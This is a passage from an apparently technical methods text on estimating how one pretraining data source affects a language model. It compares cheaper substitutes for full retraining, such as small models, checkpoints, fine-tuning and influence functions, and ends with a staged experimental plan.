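Fine-tuning a small model again takes little compute, but repeating eight pairs of pretraining runs may be impossible. An experimenter who expects to explore can instead reserve some runs at the start, look for changed behaviours in the others, and test the most promising change on the reserved runs. Each stage then has fewer runs and less statistical power. If there are too few runs to divide, the experimenter can still publish the unexpected result as exploratory and report how many outcomes they examined, so that someone else can test it.

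## What can smaller models and cheaper methods tell us?

The plan for the forum archive needs 16 training runs. Tice and colleagues reported a cost of $35,000 per run for a model with 6.9 billion parameters, so 16 runs would cost $560,000. The largest models cost far more to train. Most experimenters therefore use a cheaper substitute for full retraining, and each substitute adds an assumption.

König and colleagues distinguish substitute experiments that change the model from those that change the treatment. A small model can be trained on the source at its normal place in pretraining, but the effect may not carry over to a large model. Fine-tuning the large model on the source avoids that problem, but it estimates the effect of fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

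| Stand-in | Assumption it adds | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|---|
| A smaller model | The effect is the same at full size, or changes predictably with size | Only larger models show the behaviour |
| A shorter run | More training would not change the effect | The effect fades or grows later |
| Continued training from a checkpoint | Meeting the source late is like meeting it at its usual time | Late text can have a stronger or even an opposite effect |
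| Fine-tuning on the source | Concentrated, repeated exposure is like scattered exposure | Repetition exaggerates memorisation |
| Attribution scores | A calculation on trained models predicts what retraining would do | The approximation is poor for neural networks |

### Why several passes overstate the effect of one

Repeated fine-tuning overstates the memorisation that one pass in pretraining causes, because the effects of the passes add up and the experimenter tests the model before further training can reduce them. In the OLMo 2 experiment by Banaei and colleagues, memorisation grew roughly in proportion to exposure, and only 19% of the peak effect remained after 12,000 to 16,000 further steps. If both results held elsewhere, testing immediately after three passes would show an effect about 16 times as large (3/0.19) as testing 12,000 to 16,000 steps after one pass. The true ratio will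 vary with the learning rate and the mixture. König and colleagues warn that researchers who rely on such experiments may sacrifice a model's performance to prevent privacy leaks that pretraining would not have caused.

A test that adds a source only for a few passes at the end of training could also miss most of its benefit, if the source helps by shaping skills that a model builds up over a long run.

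Continued training from a checkpoint is closer to pretraining, because the experimenter can mix the source with ordinary text and use each document once, but the timing still differs. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, misaligned documents made the post-trained model behave better when they were present throughout training and worse when they were added only late. A test with late documents alone would therefore have shown the opposite effect to the full run.

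### How often small models pick the right data

In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models to find out how well small models predict which data will be best for larger ones. They used 25 datasets, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three seeds. Some of the datasets differ by one source, such as the Dolma collection with and without its Reddit posts. For each of the 300 pairs of datasets, they checked whether the one that gave better scores in small models also did so at 1 billion parameters.

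Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the winner in about 80% of the 300 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Each of these models takes about 2% of the compute needed to train one with a billion parameters. Every model trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so compute grows with the square of the model's size.

For a test of a single source, agreement is probably below 80%. The 80% figure includes pairs of very different datasets, which are easy to rank, while datasets that differ by only one source are usually similar. Some of the errors also come from chance, since scores at 1 billion parameters had a standard deviation between seeds of up to 2 points for some datasets. A small model could also rank two datasets correctly but give the wrong size for the effect, for example by showing a gain of 1 point where the large model gains 5.

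A more ambitious approach is to train several small sizes on each dataset and extrapolate with a scaling law, a formula for how results change with compute. Magnusson and colleagues fitted the loss as

$$L(C) = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}} + E,$$

where *C* is the compute and *A*, *α* and *E* are numbers fitted separately for each dataset, and then used another curve to convert loss into accuracy. Unlike a ranking at one size, this method can predict that one dataset will overtake another as models grow. Yet none of the eight versions they tried made better decisions than a ranking at one size with the same compute.

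A checkpoint from partway through a larger model's training predicted the winner about as accurately as a finished smaller model that had used the same compute. This result is for multiple-choice scores, and an early checkpoint could still mislead if the source's effect fades with further training.

On two programming tests, small models solved so few problems that their accuracy was almost no use for predicting which dataset would do better, but the probability they assigned to correct solutions predicted this about 80% of the time. Using probability instead of accuracy did not help on two mathematics tests. Someone studying deception in small models could likewise record the probability of a deceptive answer instead of counting deceptive answers. But as König and colleagues point out, experiments on models below a certain size cannot reveal a behaviour that emerges only above it.

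### When the comparison reverses

Even at a fixed model size, the learning rate can change which of two datasets looks better. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models with 125 million parameters on DCLM, a web dataset, and on a version of it with stricter removal of duplicates. The original gave better results at one common learning rate, but the stricter version did better at a slightly higher one.

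They explain this with an approximation for a single training step. With learning rate *η*, the loss on held-out text changes by about

$$-\eta\, a + \tfrac{1}{2}\eta^2 b,$$

where *a* measures how well the training data's gradient lines up with that of the held-out text, and *b* depends on how sharply the loss curves in that direction. Suppose dataset P has *a* = 10 and *b* = 8, while dataset Q has *a* = 9 and *b* = 4. At a learning rate of 0.1, the loss falls by 0.96 with P and 0.88 with Q. At a rate of 1, it falls by 6 with P and 7 with Q. (The numbers are invented and the units arbitrary.)

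Wang and colleagues argue that developers tune their settings to the data they choose, so datasets should be compared by the best result each can give. They ranked 23 datasets with small models and again with a larger model tuned separately for each dataset. At the usual learning rates, the rank correlation between the two rankings was below 0.75, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. It rose above 0.92 when they trained the small models with learning rates below 0.0001. They recommend rates 10 to 100 times lower than usual.

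Wang and colleagues also object that *DataDecide* used fixed settings for all datasets. Whether this matters for a test of a source depends on what the test is meant to estimate. If the developer would retune the recipe after dropping the source, the test should allow for that, but if the recipe would stay the same, fixed settings are correct. It is also doubtful that the low learning rate would help with questions about behaviour. Wang and colleagues tested it on loss and five benchmarks, with models of up to 1 billion parameters, and a model that has learned very little may not show a disposition such as deception.

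Conclusions about dose can reverse with a small change in model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) tested how many times to repeat a limited amount of Wikipedia-derived text. Models with 35 million parameters had a lower loss with 36 repetitions than with 24, but at 80 million parameters, the loss was 0.139 nats lower with 24. Running more seeds at the smaller size would not have revealed this reversal, because they would have measured the effect only at that size.

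Broad contrasts seem to carry over from small models to large ones better than details do. *Evidence-Type Competition* (2026) tested what models learned about cause and effect in 50 artificial worlds. One version of the training data produced reversed answers more often than another, both at 25 million parameters and at 1 billion. At 1 billion, the counts were 14 of 44 worlds and 3 of 50. But the large model reversed only 6 of the 17 worlds that the small model reversed, close to the 5.4 expected by chance. The rank correlation between the worlds' results was 0.87 across seeds at the small size, but only 0.08 across sizes.

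*Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) also found that, across six sizes of Pythia, the estimated contributions of training examples followed broadly similar patterns during training, but the kinds of text that contributed most varied with model size. A small model is therefore a better guide to whether a source changes the average rate of a behaviour than to which documents in the source are responsible.

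### Estimating influence without retraining

The best-known attribution scores come from influence functions, which take three steps to calculate:

1. Imagine that one training example counts slightly less in the total loss.
2. Estimate how the final weights would shift. The example's gradient gives its pull on the weights, and the Hessian, a matrix describing how the total loss curves around the final weights, determines how far they would move in response.
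3. Use the gradient of the output to convert this shift into a change in the output.

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, write the result as

$$I = g_{\text{test}}^{\top} H^{-1} g_{\text{train}},$$

where the two *g*'s are the gradients of the loss on the test example and the training example, and *H* is the Hessian. A positive score predicts that removing the training example would raise the loss on the test example. With *N* training examples and *H* taken from their average loss, the predicted rise is *I*/*N*.

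A model with one parameter, θ, shows how this works. Suppose it is trained on the values 2, 4, 6 and 12, and its loss on each value *x* is ½(θ − *x*)². Training gives the mean, θ = 6. The gradient for the value 12 is 6 − 12 = −6, and the Hessian is 1, so the estimated shift from removing that value is −6/4 = −1.5. The actual shift is −2, because the mean of 2, 4 and 6 is 4. The estimate is too small because it takes the effect of counting the value slightly less and scales it up to complete removal. With thousands of values, the gap would almost disappear.

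Larger gaps can remain in neural networks. König and colleagues, citing Bae and others (2022), write that the method's assumptions fail for frontier models because their losses are highly non-convex and their training is complex and random. The calculation assumes that training has settled at a minimum of the loss, and that a small change in the data would move this minimum smoothly. But a non-convex loss can have many minima, and retraining can lead to a different one. Developers also usually stop training a language model before it reaches any minimum. Nobody can compute and invert the full Hessian of a large model, so practical methods approximate it.

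### Checking the scores against retraining

The standard check on attribution methods is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. Researchers retrain the model on many random subsets of the training data, often half of it. For each test example, they predict each retrained model's output by adding up the attribution scores of the training examples in that model's subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs across the subsets, averaged over the test examples.

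Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, analyse three sources of error in this score. One is the randomness of retraining. If researchers average *R* seeds per subset, they observe a correlation of about

$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}},$$

where ρ is the correlation without training noise, and λ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance that the choice of subset causes. (The formula is exact for ordinary correlation, and the effect on rank correlation is similar.) The percentages below follow from the formula and the median λ in each of their three experiments.

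| Model and task | λ | Share of the true correlation visible with 1 seed | With 5 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, classifying images | 3.43 | 48% | 77% |
| BERT, matching questions to answers | 0.19 | 92% | 98% |
| GPT-2, predicting Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 85% | 96% |

Adding more subsets does not remove this error. Vary and colleagues instead train on each subset with at least two seeds, estimate the noise from how much the results differ, and correct for it. They reproduced the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer retrainings.

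The attribution scores are also noisy, since they depend on which trained model the researchers use to compute them. Averaging over several models helps, and Vary and colleagues could use a few models to predict how much averaging over many would help. The remaining error comes from using too few subsets, which biases the rank correlation. After they corrected this bias in an image experiment, 32 subsets gave as accurate a score as 96 without the correction.

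A low LDS can therefore reflect a noisy evaluation as well as a poor attribution method. Even a high LDS is weak evidence that the method can predict the effect of removing a whole source. If a source has 1,000 documents in a much larger dataset, a random half of the data will nearly always contain between 450 and 550 of them, so none of the retrained models comes close to lacking the source.

Researchers can also compute attribution scores with small models. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) did this for image classifiers and found that the LDS fell only from 0.21 to 0.19 when the scores came from models up to 1,000 times smaller. As the paper acknowledges, even 0.21 indicates weak agreement.

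### LoRIF's test with single removals

LoRIF is an influence method that compresses the stored gradients to make it practical for large models. Li and colleagues tested it directly by removing single examples and retraining. They chose 50 of 1,024 Wikipedia passages at random before computing any scores. For each of 50 seeds, they trained GPT-2 once on all the passages and 50 more times with a different one of the chosen passages left out, for a total of 2,550 runs. Runs with the same seed had the same starting weights and batches, except that the batch that lost a passage had seven examples instead of eight.

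They averaged each passage's effect over the 50 seeds and compared these effects with the scores. The rank correlation, averaged over 487 test passages, was 0.397 for LoRIF and 0.365 for LoGRA, an earlier method. If scores and effects are roughly normally distributed, LoRIF's correlation means that it puts about 64% of pairs of passages in the right order.

The agreement is real but modest, and the conditions were favourable. Each passage made up about a thousandth of the training data, and the model trained on it three times, so it had a much larger effect than one document has in pretraining. The 95% interval for LoRIF, 0.385 to 0.408, also looks too narrow. It accounts for the choice of test passages but not for the choice of the 50 removed passages, and removing a different 50 might have given a noticeably different figure.

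Li and colleagues also removed larger groups from a set of 232,585 passages, using ten test passages and three seeds. Removing the highest-scoring 1% for a test passage raised that passage's perplexity by 2.9 on average, and removing the lowest-scoring 1% lowered it by 0.7. Deleting text also shortened the training runs, so neither figure measures only the effect of the removed passages. But both deletions shortened training equally, so the difference of 3.5 between the two results is good evidence that the scores can separate helpful groups from harmful ones.

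### A staged plan

An experimenter can use the cheap methods to decide which expensive runs are worth doing.

| Stage | What to do | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | Rank the candidate sources with attribution scores | Removing high-scoring and low-scoring sources from small models gives similar results |
| Small models | Train many pairs at two or more sizes | The effect is negligible at every size with no sign of growth, or its direction changes with size |
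| Larger models | Train a few pairs near the target size | The source did not reach the model, or the result rules out the predicted effect |

Screening is useful when there are dozens of candidate sources. Someone testing a claim about one source can skip it, and a low score is no reason to drop a source that other evidence points to. Similarity to the model's output is a poor substitute for attribution. In a test by Li and colleagues with a 7-billion-parameter model, a similarity search found training examples that a grader rated as more relevant than LoGRA's, but one more training step on them raised the probability of the model's answer only about a quarter as much as a step on LoGRA's examples. If the scores fail the check in the table, the experimenter should choose sources on other grounds.

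The small models should be large enough to show the behaviour. At *DataDecide*'s ratio of tokens to parameters, training 20 pairs of models with 150 million parameters each takes less compute than training one model with a billion parameters. Some of the pairs should use a different but equally reasonable learning rate, because a result that depends on that choice is a poor basis for extrapolating to larger models. If the interval is too wide to decide, more small runs are a better use of money than a large one.

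Before the larger runs, the experimenter uses the small-model results to predict the effect and writes the prediction down. With four pairs of large runs, a standard deviation of 2 points between runs and no correlation within pairs, the test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is about 6 points or more. If the predicted effect is 3 points, the experimenter needs more large pairs or should stop at the small models. If the large runs rule out the predicted effect, the earlier finding may still hold for small models, but the experimenter cannot claim it for large ones.

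The plan works better for finding effects than for ruling them out, because each stage can reject a source that has an effect. Suppose such a source has a 70% chance of passing the screening and an 80% chance of passing each of the two later stages. Its chance of passing all three is only about 45%. To estimate how much the screening misses, the experimenter can also send a few randomly chosen low-scoring sources to the small models.
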